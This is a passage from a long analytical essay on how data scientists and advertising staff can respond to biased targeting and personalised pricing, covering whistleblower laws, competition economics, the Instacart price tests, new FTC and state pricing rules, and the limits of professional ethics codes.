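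The advertising leaders who wrote the memo said that agencies excused inaction by citing "client choice" and "avoiding legal risk", according to The Media Leader's *Anonymous group of senior ad industry leaders warns of industry-wide moral failing*. Drumwright and Murphy had heard much the same excuses a quarter-century earlier. The leaders also complained that working groups gave people "space for talk without power for action".

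DeSmog reported that more than 800 employees at Interpublic, a large advertising group that has since merged with its rival Omnicom, signed a letter asking the chief executive to drop polluting clients such as the oil company Saudi Aramco. Senior executives suggested that the organisers set up a working group to explore the issue. Staff said the campaign then lost momentum, and Aramco remained one of the group's biggest clients.

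The memo shows that some experienced people consider it unsafe to criticise their industry under their own names. One member told DeSmog that they feared professional repercussions. The members chose to join a group run by campaigners, so the memo can't show how many colleagues agree with them, and outsiders can't check their accounts. The memo mainly covered climate, hate speech and diversity, so it is only indirect evidence about biased targeting or ad delivery.

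The industry census has a much larger sample, with more than 14,000 responses in 2025. It is run by the Advertising Association, which represents British advertisers, agencies, media owners and technology companies. Only 40 per cent of respondents considered advertising a trustworthy industry and 44 per cent thought it had a positive effect on society, yet 78 per cent enjoyed working in it. *All In 2025* (2025), the association's commentary, raises the possibility that trust and social impact don't matter to these people, or that they struggle to reconcile the job with their beliefs. In Drumwright and Murphy's terms, those who struggle would be keeping work and personal values apart.

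Big Issue's *I used to like working in advertising*, by a pseudonymous advertising professional, infers from the association's figures that 60 per cent disagreed that advertising was trustworthy. The published results don't support that, since the 60 per cent who didn't agree could include people with no opinion. The column also lists the replies that employees got when they objected, including "We are not political arbiters" and an appeal to shareholders' interests.

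The census is voluntary, and its trust figures don't show whether anyone had objected to a campaign or what happened next. Distrust also doesn't seem to make many people leave. A quarter of respondents expected to leave their company within a year, but 71 per cent of those gave better pay or prospects as a main reason, according to The Media Leader. The results do suggest who might feel least secure about complaining. The association reported in *2025 All In Census tracks industry's steady progress on talent and inclusion* (2025) that 16 per cent of Black respondents had experienced discrimination at their current company, the highest share of any group, followed by 12 per cent of Asian and Muslim respondents and 10 per cent of women.

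### Reframe, escalate, refuse, leave or go public

The least risky way for an employee to raise bias is to present it as a defect in the product. Kate very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and offered instead to help them make "a better product". This can work when correcting the bias would also raise sales. But it would have failed with the eight car-loan applicants, where the shortlist with three women lost the seller 11 per cent of its approvals. An analyst who had argued only about product quality would have had no argument left for that shortlist.

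She can also take the matter to someone more senior, but this requires an ally with power. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support delaying another team's launch, because they would gain nothing from it. Dawson passes on ethics scholars' advice to find powerful allies, rehearse what to say and bring an alternative that still gives the client a good result. In the case of the job ad, the analyst could report that the second photograph raises women's share of the audience from 30 to 45 per cent and adds six cents to the cost of each click. The client can quickly approve or reject that option, whereas a general accusation of bias would probably start an argument.

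An employee who refuses to do the work avoids taking part but seldom stops the campaign, because a manager can give the work to someone else. A professional code may make a refusal easier to defend. Refusal is most effective when the firm would struggle to replace the person, which is a bad assumption in an industry that has recently cut thousands of jobs. The Interpublic letter suggests that having many employees object together isn't enough either, although its signatories only made a demand and, as far as is known, did not stop work.

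Doteveryone's *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* (2019) reports that 28 per cent of British technology workers surveyed had seen decisions they thought could harm people or society, and that 18 per cent of those workers left their jobs as a result. Among people working in AI, 59 per cent had seen such decisions, and 27 per cent of them left. This means that about 5 per cent of all the technology workers surveyed, and 16 per cent of those in AI, had left a job for this reason. The survey is seven years old, so these shares may have changed.

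Employees who leave can put pressure on an agency, whose main cost is its staff, but the agency also loses the people most likely to notice the next problem. Wilkins and Coleman found that advertising professionals with longer careers scored lower on moral reasoning. The industry may have changed them, or those with stronger objections may have left.

Going public can have by far the largest effect, but it is also the most dangerous choice. The internal Meta documents on scam ads gave senators and state lawyers evidence that no outsider could have collected. An agency analyst may have little to reveal, because the platform holds most of the data. The British memo was anonymous, which protected its writers but made its claims harder to verify.

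An analyst who finds that a campaign's audience is skewed probably has the best chance of changing it, at the least risk to herself, if she proposes an alternative early and shows what it would cost. If the fairer version would clearly lose money, persuasion is much less likely to work, and her willingness to take the concern further may depend on whether the law protects her.

### Whistleblower protection in 2026

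American employers can dismiss most staff for almost any reason that a statute or contract doesn't forbid. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, so an employee's protection depends on which law she believes the firm has broken. Britain and the European Union have broader laws, though the EU's has an important gap.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a warning about bias? |
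|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (US) | Employees and job applicants | Yes, for bias in employment; courts have generally not extended it to the treatment of customers |
| Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 (US) | Staff who work on consumer finance at lenders and their service providers | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes it breaks federal consumer finance law, including the law on credit discrimination |
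| Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 (US) | Mainly staff of publicly traded companies | Only if the matter also involves certain kinds of fraud, such as misleading investors |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees in California | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes that the bias is illegal |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | Certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced AI models | No; it mainly concerns catastrophic risks |
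| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Britain) | Workers | Usually, if they reasonably believe that the bias is illegal and that reporting it is in the public interest |
| Whistleblower Directive of 2019 (EU) | Workers | Only if the bias also breaks a law on the directive's list, such as data protection; equality law is not on it |

The furniture chain's American analysts would probably have federal protection if they warned that the store-card model discriminated against women, because the card is a consumer credit product, but probably not if they warned that the website charged women more for sofas. In California they might be protected in both cases, since state law bans businesses from charging different prices for similar services based on sex, as well as other kinds of discrimination against customers.

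Even the warning about the card is less protected than it was. An analyst who reports unequal effects without evidence of intent must show that she reasonably believed they were illegal. Her employer can now dispute that by citing this year's removal of disparate impact from the credit rules. She could cite the court rulings on the statute in reply, but if she were fired, her protection would depend on that legal argument.

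The agency's analyst is in an even weaker position. Under the consumer finance act, a firm is not a service provider merely because it sells advertising space or provides routine business support. Whether that exception covers an agency that chooses the audience for a credit card ad could depend on what the agency does for its client.

British workers have a simpler case to make because the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in services to the public, including indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. A data scientist at a British retailer can therefore usually point to a legal duty that a biased pricing or targeting model might breach.

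All these laws work mainly after the employer has retaliated. Under the American consumer finance act, a dismissed employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and must show that her warning contributed to the dismissal. If her manager instead passes her over for promotion a year after she delayed a launch, the connection is much harder to prove.

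## How competition limits what one firm will do alone

A firm may protect analysts who report bias and still feel unable to act on what they find. If correcting a model reduces sales, some of the lost sales will go to rivals that have not corrected theirs, just as an agency that questions a client's brief can lose the account to another agency. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the unfair model earns, whether outsiders find out about it, and what happens to the firm if they do.

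### Two retailers and one unfair model

Suppose two retailers compete for the same shoppers, and each can adopt a profitable model that treats some of those shoppers unfairly. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first retailer's profit listed first.

| | Second retailer refrains | Second retailer adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **First retailer refrains** | 10 and 10 | 6 and 12 |
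| **First retailer adopts** | 12 and 6 | 8 and 8 |

If the second retailer refrains, the first earns $12 million a year by adopting the model and $10 million by refraining. If the second adopts, the first earns $8 million by adopting and $6 million by refraining. Adopting earns the first retailer $2 million more either way, and the second faces the same choice. Both therefore adopt and earn $8 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A manager who dislikes the model can still refuse it, but the firm then earns $2 million a year less, and the shoppers who leave for the rival are subject to the same model there.

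A legal penalty deters the retailers only if its probability times its size exceeds $2 million. If a retailer expects a 10 per cent chance of a fine each year, the fine has to exceed $20 million, and at 1 per cent it has to exceed $200 million. A fine of about $115,000, the amount Meta paid in its 2022 settlement, would not deter either retailer even if it were certain.

If the expected penalty is high enough, both retailers refrain and earn 10 instead of 8. A firm that uses an unfair model may therefore sincerely support a law against it.

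The retailers might also restrain each other without a law. Suppose each refrains at first but adopts the model permanently once the other does. A retailer that adopts the model first then gains $2 million in the first year (12 instead of 10) and loses $2 million in every later year (8 instead of 10), so this is worthwhile only if it cares very little about the future. But each has to know what the other is doing, which is hard because a retailer can rarely inspect a rival's model, and harder with twenty retailers.

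These numbers apply only if the unfair model mainly takes customers from the other firm. If it extracted more money from everyone, both retailers might earn 11 after adopting it, and neither would want a law. The unfair model must also be profitable. A model that overlooks women who would have accepted the furniture chain's store card loses money, and a rival can win those women as customers. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition hurts prejudiced employers in the same way, because they turn down good workers. Competition may therefore help to remove bias that loses a firm money, but make profitable bias harder to remove.

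### Does competition make people behave worse?

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition can spread bad conduct even among owners who care about ethics. Suppose a shoe manufacturer would rather not employ children. Competitors who do employ them have lower costs and cut their prices, so the manufacturer has to cut prices too, and its owner's income falls. Shleifer assumes that people behave less ethically when they become poorer. The owner eventually hires children or goes out of business. He makes similar arguments about bribery, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities.

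Shleifer doubts that customers will solve the problem, because in the short run most want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. Persuasion and boycotts work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more. By that reasoning, a famous retailer is a better target for a fairness campaign than a little-known seller of sales leads. Shleifer also doubts that regulation will work well, especially where enforcement is weak.

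Yet he is optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as shoppers and through their governments. He argues from examples and doesn't measure how much competition matters. Long-run improvement is also little help to a retailer that has to set prices this year.

Later theory is more mixed. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) concludes that intense competition does not change the behaviour of profitable suppliers that judge actions by their consequences, though it may lower standards at highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms react to new rivals by specialising.

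If emotion matters this much, competition may do the most harm when the unfair choice provokes little emotion. Many analysts would probably be disgusted if asked to charge someone more for a hotel room because she was travelling to a funeral, but nobody seems to have had that reaction to CarCorp's credit-score threshold of 500.

To test whether markets change individuals' behaviour, Falk and Szech offered people money to let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed (*Morals and Markets*, 2013). About 46 per cent of those who decided alone accepted €10, whereas 72 per cent of sellers who bargained with a buyer agreed to a price of €10 or less. But Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later found that the gap disappeared when people who decided alone also faced the choice repeatedly, as the traders had. Repetition, rather than trade, seems to have weakened their reluctance. This is a concern for data scientists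 too, because they make many similar small decisions.

In the broadest test, a 2023 project by Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 45 research teams each designed an experiment on competition and moral behaviour, with more than 18,000 participants in total. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, but the results varied widely with the design. This suggests that competition alone doesn't make most people cheat. However, the participants had no client or job to lose, so the experiments can't show what people do when their firm might fail.

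### When restraint pays

The two-retailer table leaves out how customers and employees react when they learn about the unfair model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that shoppers find out, and that the retailer then loses $15 million in profit. The expected loss is $1.5 million, which is less than the gain from adopting the model. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a $15 million fine raises the expected loss to $2.25 million, which is more than the gain. The risks of reputational damage and a modest fine can together deter a firm when neither would do so alone.

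There is good evidence that customers buy less from firms whose prices they resent. Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, ran a 28-month randomised experiment with more than 50,000 of a retailer's customers. People who bought a product and later saw the retailer selling it for less bought less from it afterwards. The effect was largest among the retailer's most valuable customers. These customers were comparing a price with one they had paid themselves earlier, but a shopper who learns that her neighbour paid less may well react the same way.

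Good conduct can also help a firm recruit. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real firm and advertised data-entry jobs. Describing the firm as socially responsible attracted 25 per cent more applicants, about as many as a 36 per cent rise in wages would have. However, a firm can easily describe charitable work in a job advert. A retailer that quietly turns down a profitable model has less to show applicants, who would have to trust its account.

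Both rewards require outsiders to know what the firm does. Shoppers can compare the prices they pay, but a woman who never saw a job ad has nothing to compare. Reputation therefore probably gives firms more reason to set prices fairly than to target ads fairly.

### What data scientists build to personalise prices

Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about a person to set their price or discount. It differs from dynamic pricing, where the price changes with supply and demand but is the same for everyone at a given moment.

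To build a personalized pricing system, a retailer's data scientists can first show customers different prices at random and record who buys. They then train a model on the results to estimate each customer's chance of buying at each price, using data such as location and past purchases. Finally, software picks the price or coupon with the highest expected profit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in January 2025 that pricing firms could use a shopper's precise location, browser history and mouse movements (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose ‘personalized pricing’ as technology enables surveillance*). The firms it examined had worked with at least 250 clients.

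Suppose the furniture chain sells a side table that costs it $60. Half of the 2,000 interested shoppers live near a rival store.

| Price | Buyers near a rival (of 1,000) | Buyers with no rival nearby (of 1,000) | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 600 | 700 | $39,000 |
| $100 | 350 | 650 | $40,000 |
| $110 | 150 | 600 | $37,500 |

If the chain has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $100. If it can tell the groups apart, it charges $90 near a rival and $110 elsewhere, and its profit rises by a fifth to $48,000. Shoppers near a rival save $10, and 250 more of them can buy the table. The other shoppers pay $10 more, and 50 fewer of them buy it.

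Whether this is unfair to a protected group depends on where its members live. If older, disabled or Black shoppers are more likely to live far from a rival, they pay more on average even though the model has no data on age, disability or race. But a model may also offer discounts to people with little money, because they are often quicker to reject a high price.

Empirical results are similarly mixed. Dubé and Misra (2023) used a pricing experiment at a recruitment website to set personalised prices for its business customers. They estimated that these prices would raise expected profits by 19 per cent over the best single price and leave customers as a whole worse off, although more than 60 per cent of them would pay less. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) reviews this and other research and concludes that consumers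 are less likely to benefit as pricing methods become more sophisticated.

The FTC also cites a finding by Rhodes and Zhou that consumers can be worse off when only some companies personalise prices than when all or none do. So one retailer's restraint won't necessarily help shoppers overall. Competition limits how much a firm can overcharge because shoppers can go elsewhere, but they have to know they are paying more.

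### The Instacart price tests

The best-documented recent case involves random price tests, the first of the three steps. Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, bought the pricing company Eversight in 2022 and offered its software to retailers. Instacart claimed the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent and its profit on extra sales by 2 to 5 per cent.

For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), three advocacy and consumer groups asked volunteers to fill identical Instacart baskets at the same time. In September 2025, 437 people took part, at two Target stores and three Safeway stores, and the researchers analysed the 193 usable records. They found more than one price for 74 per cent of the products, and the highest price for those products was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. The same basket in Seattle cost between $114.34 and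 $123.93.

The researchers looked for links between prices and shoppers' age, race, sex and income but found no statistically meaningful ones. Their sample was small and unrepresentative, so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result fits Instacart's statement, reported in Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), that it had assigned prices at random and had not used personal data.

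If the prices were random, the best-known figure from the study is misleading. Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could mean a "cost swing" of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, or 7 per cent of its grocery spending. A family would pay that much more than another only if it got the high prices week after week while the other got the low ones. Most random differences would even out over a year.

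The tests still matter because they produce the data that a personalised pricing model needs. Groundwork Collaborative reports that Instacart's technology could take account of age, sex and household income, though the group didn't show that any retailer had used it that way. Instacart had told retailers, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out. It had offered the testing service since 2023, and it took hundreds of volunteers to expose it. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes the complaints that preceded the decision, which came from shoppers and at least 12 members of Congress. Reuters had also reported an FTC investigation, so it is impossible to say how much Instacart was protecting its reputation and how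 much it was responding to the threat of legal action.

Instacart was also unusually well placed to stop. It withdrew the tool from every retailer on its platform at once, so no grocer there had to give it up while a competitor on the platform kept it. In the two-retailer example, a shared supplier that withdrew the tool from both firms would move each from 8 to 10. But retailers can still buy pricing software elsewhere, and Instacart still lets them test promotions and discounts.

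There is less evidence about other firms. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, notes that many people suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies of personalising prices, but that public evidence is limited. Target, which has more than $100 billion in annual sales, paid only $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors over prices that varied with where a customer was standing. Advocates have long accused the supermarket chain Kroger of surveillance pricing, but Kroger denies it and says it doesn't use personal data to change prices on its digital shelf labels.

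### Disclosure rules and bans

On 19 August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing. When shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a firm would have to state clearly that the price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on, and what types of data it uses. The FTC considers it misleading to tell a customer only that a price is "specially selected". It would probably accept a notice that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases from the same account.

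The FTC approved the proposal 2-0 and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even if adopted, the statement would not bind anyone, and the FTC would have to prove in each case that a firm had broken an existing law. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target and Uber, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

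States and cities have gone further. This table draws on *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) and on Smalley.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Firms must disclose when an algorithm sets a price from a customer's personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Ban | Passed in June 2026; the governor had not signed it by mid-November |
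| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to raise food prices | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services; disclosure for other businesses | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries; shoppers can sue | Takes effect on 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council approved it on 12 November 2026 |

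Legislators disagree about digital shelf labels, which let a store change its prices within seconds. New Jersey froze new installations for one year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026), while New York's legislators did not restrict them (Campbell, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026).

As before, these laws deter retailers only if the expected fines exceed the gain from breaking them. If a personalised price earns a retailer $2 more per order, a $1,000 fine is enough only if New York City fines more than one order in 500. City inspectors could hardly check that many, since each check requires finding what other people paid. Private lawsuits may increase the risk to retailers. New Jersey's law lets shoppers sue, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC proposes policy statement on personalized pricing*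 (2026) also describes a growing number of class actions over the use of consumer data in pricing.

### Is disclosure enough?

The argument for disclosing personalised prices and going no further is that shoppers can protect themselves and no one loses a discount. The FTC points out that a customer who knows a price is personalised can browse privately, correct false data about herself or buy from another store. Disclosure also makes an unfair price more likely to damage the firm's reputation.

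The National Retail Federation, a US trade group, answered the proposal by defending loyalty and reward schemes, according to PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*. Lent and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises businesses, think many state bills may be too broad. The side-table example supports part of this objection. A ban would return the price to $100 for everyone. The price would fall by $10 for shoppers far from a rival but rise by $10 for those near one, and 250 of those nearby shoppers would no longer buy the table.

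*5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, urges the Federal Trade Commission to limit harmful uses of personal data and give people control over how firms use their data. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) supports an outright ban on surveillance pricing and traces the practice to companies' growing collection of personal data.

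One of the FTC's examples shows why disclosure may not be enough. In it, a food delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave their homes. A notice would tell such a customer why her dinner costs more, but she still couldn't go out to buy it. If every delivery company did the same, switching wouldn't get her a lower price. The agency declined to say whether a fully disclosed price could still be unfair. Since it stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, it would probably take no action over disclosed pricing that unintentionally cost Black shoppers more.

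Banning higher prices for groups with few alternatives, and requiring disclosure of everything else, seems better than either remedy alone. It would protect the housebound customer and leave most discounts in place. But the ban would be hard to draft, because a discount for some customers is a higher price for the rest. The furniture chain could set a list price of $110 and send a $20 coupon to everyone near a rival, and customers would pay the same prices as before. New York City exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", and much will depend on whether the city counts such a coupon.

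These laws also give data scientists a new argument for fairness work inside the firm. A retailer can't describe the data behind a price unless someone has traced it, and Lent and colleagues advise retailers to map the data that enters their pricing algorithms. An analyst who gets time for that work could also check which customers pay more. Her manager has less reason to worry about losing sales when competitors must follow the same law.

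### Why rivals can't simply agree on a standard

The two retailers would each earn $2 million more if they could agree not to personalise prices, but in the United States such an agreement could break competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn price-fixing between competitors whatever its purpose. An agreement never to personalise prices would restrict how rivals compete on price, even though it wouldn't fix the price itself, so most company lawyers would probably advise against it.

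This suspicion is reasonable because the agreement raises the retailers' combined profit from $16 million to $20 million, and some of that money may come from customers. In the side-table example, shoppers near a rival would lose their $90 price. A judge can't easily tell whether two firms gave up personalised pricing because it was unfair or because it had started a price war.

The advertising industry's best-known attempt at a joint standard ended in a lawsuit. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, started the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM wrote common definitions of harmful content, such as hate speech, so that advertisers could avoid placing ads beside it. It dealt with where ads appeared and did not address bias in who saw them.

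In a July 2024 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organising boycotts, including of Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. The next month Twitter, by then called X, sued the federation and several large advertisers. The federation closed GARM within days. It denied breaking competition law and said the allegations misrepresented GARM's work and had drained its limited resources.

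GARM's critics argued that large advertisers acting together can ruin a publisher that none of them could seriously hurt alone, and that each advertiser should decide independently where to spend. Its defenders replied that the standards were voluntary, that members made their own decisions and that no company should have to pay to appear beside hate speech. GARM's closure didn't settle the argument, because a small non-profit may shut down a lawful project to avoid the cost of defending it.

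Competition orders have since restricted agency groups. In 2025, the FTC allowed Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged company did not agree with others to keep ads away from publishers because of the publishers' political or ideological views. A client can still tell the agency where its own ads should not appear. The FTC said the order was meant to prevent collusion between a few very large ad buyers. Critics saw it as a way to steer advertising money towards outlets the government favoured.

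An agreement among agencies to test job ads for delivery skew would be quite different from a boycott, because it wouldn't cut off any publisher or fix any price, and each agency could still decide what to do with the results. The legal risk would be lower still if the agencies published the method and left everyone free to ignore it. But an agency that skips a voluntary test saves money, which is the same problem the two retailers started with. If the agencies punished those that skipped it, for instance by refusing to work with them, the agreement would start to look like a boycott.

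## Whether professional codes change behaviour

Agencies would find it legally risky to punish rivals for ignoring a shared standard, but a profession has more freedom to discipline its own members. If every data scientist refused to work on a credit card campaign that passed over women, an agency could refuse it without losing the account, because the client couldn't find anyone else to do the work. Law and medicine work somewhat like this. Data scientists have several codes of ethics, but very little makes them binding.

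### Why a lawyer's refusal counts

American states license lawyers, and practising law without a licence is usually a crime. A state's highest court can suspend or withdraw a lawyer's licence, normally after a disciplinary body has investigated. A client can dismiss a lawyer who refuses to present false evidence, but any replacement faces the same rule and penalty. Medical boards have similar powers over doctors.

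A voluntary code is much weaker than one enforced through licensing, even if most people follow it. Suppose a client is willing to approach ten agencies, and the data scientist at each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing the work. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the client will probably get its campaign. If the fear of losing a licence raised the refusal rate to 99 per cent, all ten would refuse about 90 per cent of the time.

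A binding code doesn't always favour the public. Lawyers' rules strongly emphasise loyalty to the client and confidentiality. The company lawyers who worried that a bias test would create evidence for a lawsuit were probably following their code.

### Certificates without a licence

Anyone can call themselves a data scientist. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, a British learned society, states that there is "currently no professional framework" for people in the field. The Institute belongs to the Alliance for Data Science Professionals, a group of mainly British societies that now certifies data scientists. The Alliance dates from 2021, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Advanced Data Science Professional*, and awarded its first advanced certificates in 2022. It keeps a public register of holders.

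The scheme has since reached the United States. The American Statistical Association's *Guidelines for Voluntary Professional Data Science Certification* (2026) require two years' experience for the basic certificate and five for the advanced one. Applicants submit a portfolio of their work for other professionals to review, and there is no exam. They must join the association and remain members to keep the certificate, according to STATtrak (2026), the association's careers site.

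The OR Society's *Data Science Professional Certification* explains that assessors consider how applicants approach ethics, and holders also commit to a code of conduct. This gives the Alliance a standard and a certificate that depends on meeting it, two of the things that make a lawyer's code binding. But data scientists don't need the certificate to work. A holder who loses it can keep the same job, and if she refuses work, her employer can give it to a colleague who isn't certified.

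BCS's *alliance for data science professionals* lists British fees of £50 to apply for the basic certificate and £26 a year to keep it. A data scientist who finds the code inconvenient can let the certificate lapse and save the annual fee. This would change if large clients insisted on certified staff, but there seems to be no evidence that advertisers do.

### What the codes ask about bias

The best-known code in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international membership society. ACM (2018) wrote it for everyone who works with computers. The Data Science Association wrote one for data scientists. The University of Guelph's course text *Ethics & Do No Harm* reprints much of that code alongside an oath from the National Academy of Sciences.

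The advertising industry has produced guides for companies instead. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for digital advertising, published *Understanding Bias in AI for Marketing* (2021). Barnard wrote *Data Ethics* (2020) for the World Federation of Advertisers while he was a senior lawyer at Unilever.

| Text | What it asks about bias | What ignoring it can cost |
|---|---|---|
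| ACM code | Do not discriminate; take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning | At most, expulsion from ACM |
| Data Science Association code | Warn the client of hidden risks in relying on the results | No licence depends on it |
| Data science oath | Remember that algorithmic bias can cause disparities; when personalising, look for a path to fair treatment | Nothing |
| IAB guide | Look for bias in every phase of a project, from the first idea to the live campaign | Nothing; it calls itself a "starting point" |
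| World Federation of Advertisers guide | Respect, fairness, accountability and transparency; diverse data and teams | Nothing; it is "advice only" |

Suppose an agency's data scientist finds that a furniture chain's store card campaign made offers to 30 per cent of qualified men and 18 per cent of qualified women. Under the ACM code, "prejudicial discrimination" by sex is an explicit violation, but nobody intended to exclude women. The code also tells members to avoid building systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people", and adds that failing to design for inclusiveness "may constitute unfair discrimination". A conscientious reader could decide either way on whether the campaign violated the code. The code sets no acceptable gap, and its preamble says that it is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems.

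The Data Science Association's code is clearer, and it favours the client. Much of its wording closely follows the rules for American lawyers. It requires a data scientist to follow the client's decisions about objectives, and to keep the client's information confidential unless disclosure would prevent death, serious injury, or a crime or fraud that would cause substantial financial harm. The chain's data scientist would have to tell the chain about any risk she saw in relying on the model. If the chain kept the model anyway and the skew was legal, she could not tell anyone else.

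A tougher rule in the code, as InformationWeek's *Data Scientists Create Code Of Professional Conduct* reports, requires a data scientist whose client uses data science to "communicate a false reality" to try to persuade the client to stop and, if necessary, tell the authorities. That rule would cover a false claim about a product, but probably not an accurate model that selects a skewed audience. The code defines 56 terms, including "cherry picking" and "Hammurabi Risk Management", but not bias or discrimination.

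The ACM code is more permissive about disclosure. It allows members to give confidential information to the appropriate authorities if the information is evidence of a breach of the code itself. A data scientist who had promised to follow both codes could therefore be allowed to report the campaign under the ACM code but forbidden to do so under the other.

The codes can also make it harder to test for bias. ACM tells members to collect as little personal information as possible and not to reuse it for a new purpose without consent. An analyst who wants customers' race for a bias test could cite the rule on machine-learning risks, but a lawyer could refuse her request on privacy grounds under the same code. In *a hippocratic oath for data science*, Eubanks (2018) describes draft principles by a group mainly from industry and universities, and calls them "ambitious, if vague". One specific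 principle was that data scientists should reduce bias by removing data on race, gender, disability and religion where possible. A lead seller that followed this advice could still send dealers mostly male leads, but would no longer have the gender data needed to detect it.

The IAB's guide warns that a model can still be biased after its builders remove sensitive variables, because the rest of the data may reflect old prejudices. It divides the work among the "requestor" who wants the system, the "builders", including data scientists, and the legal team. Under the guide, the requestor offers guidance but probably does "not own the final decisions". At an agency, however, the client who requested the campaign usually does own them, so the guide assigns the most responsibility to people who may have no power to change the brief.

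Barnard handles this point better because he addresses the advertisers who pay. He advises them to hold their suppliers to their own ethical standards. He also describes a ride-hailing company that can tell that a customer is in a dangerous area at 2 a.m. with 5 per cent of her phone battery left. The company could pick her up first or charge her more, and Barnard thinks its ethics will determine which it does. Several American states have since decided that the law should govern some pricing choices like this.

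Newer texts are no more precise. The *Data scientists Bi fold leaflet* (2025), from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, encourages data scientists to follow the official Code of Practice for Statistics wherever they work, and lists protection against bias among the benefits. In a book on AI skills for the Advertising Association, Shek (2026) treats bias in targeting mainly as something for skilled staff to watch for. He writes that AI can remove human bias by focusing on performance instead of demographic stereotypes, though it may also repeat biases in its training data. But even accurate predictions can skew an ad's audience, as in the job-ad auction.

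### Two to five cases a year

Of these bodies, only ACM has a published enforcement record, and it is short. Under its procedure, someone must normally complain within 180 days, and the chair of the ethics committee can decline to pursue the case. The proceedings are confidential. If the accused member contests the result, the case can go to ACM's governing council, where three-quarters of all council members must agree to impose a penalty. Penalties include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or journals and, at worst, expulsion.

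An article in Communications of the ACM from about 2023 said that ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code, of which 2 to 5 were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, so there was about one such complaint a year for every 20,000 to 50,000 members. It seems more likely that few people think of complaining to ACM about a product than that members almost never break the code.

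By contrast, ACM received about 100 complaints a year about plagiarism and other publishing offences, and could act on about 35. This makes sense because ACM runs journals and conferences and can exclude people from them. Exclusion is a serious penalty for a professor, but it would barely affect an analyst at an advertising agency who may never have submitted a paper. The complaints procedure also applies only to individual members, so nobody can use it against the agency that told the analyst to run the campaign.

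### An experiment with eleven dilemmas

A code without penalties might still work if reading it changed how people think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the others that it rested on the ACM code. They showed the second group a short version of the code and gave them a link to the full text.

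Everyone then responded to the same 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The researchers took most of the dilemmas from questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data, copying code and being honest with customers. They based two on the news, including one that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during inspectors' tests.

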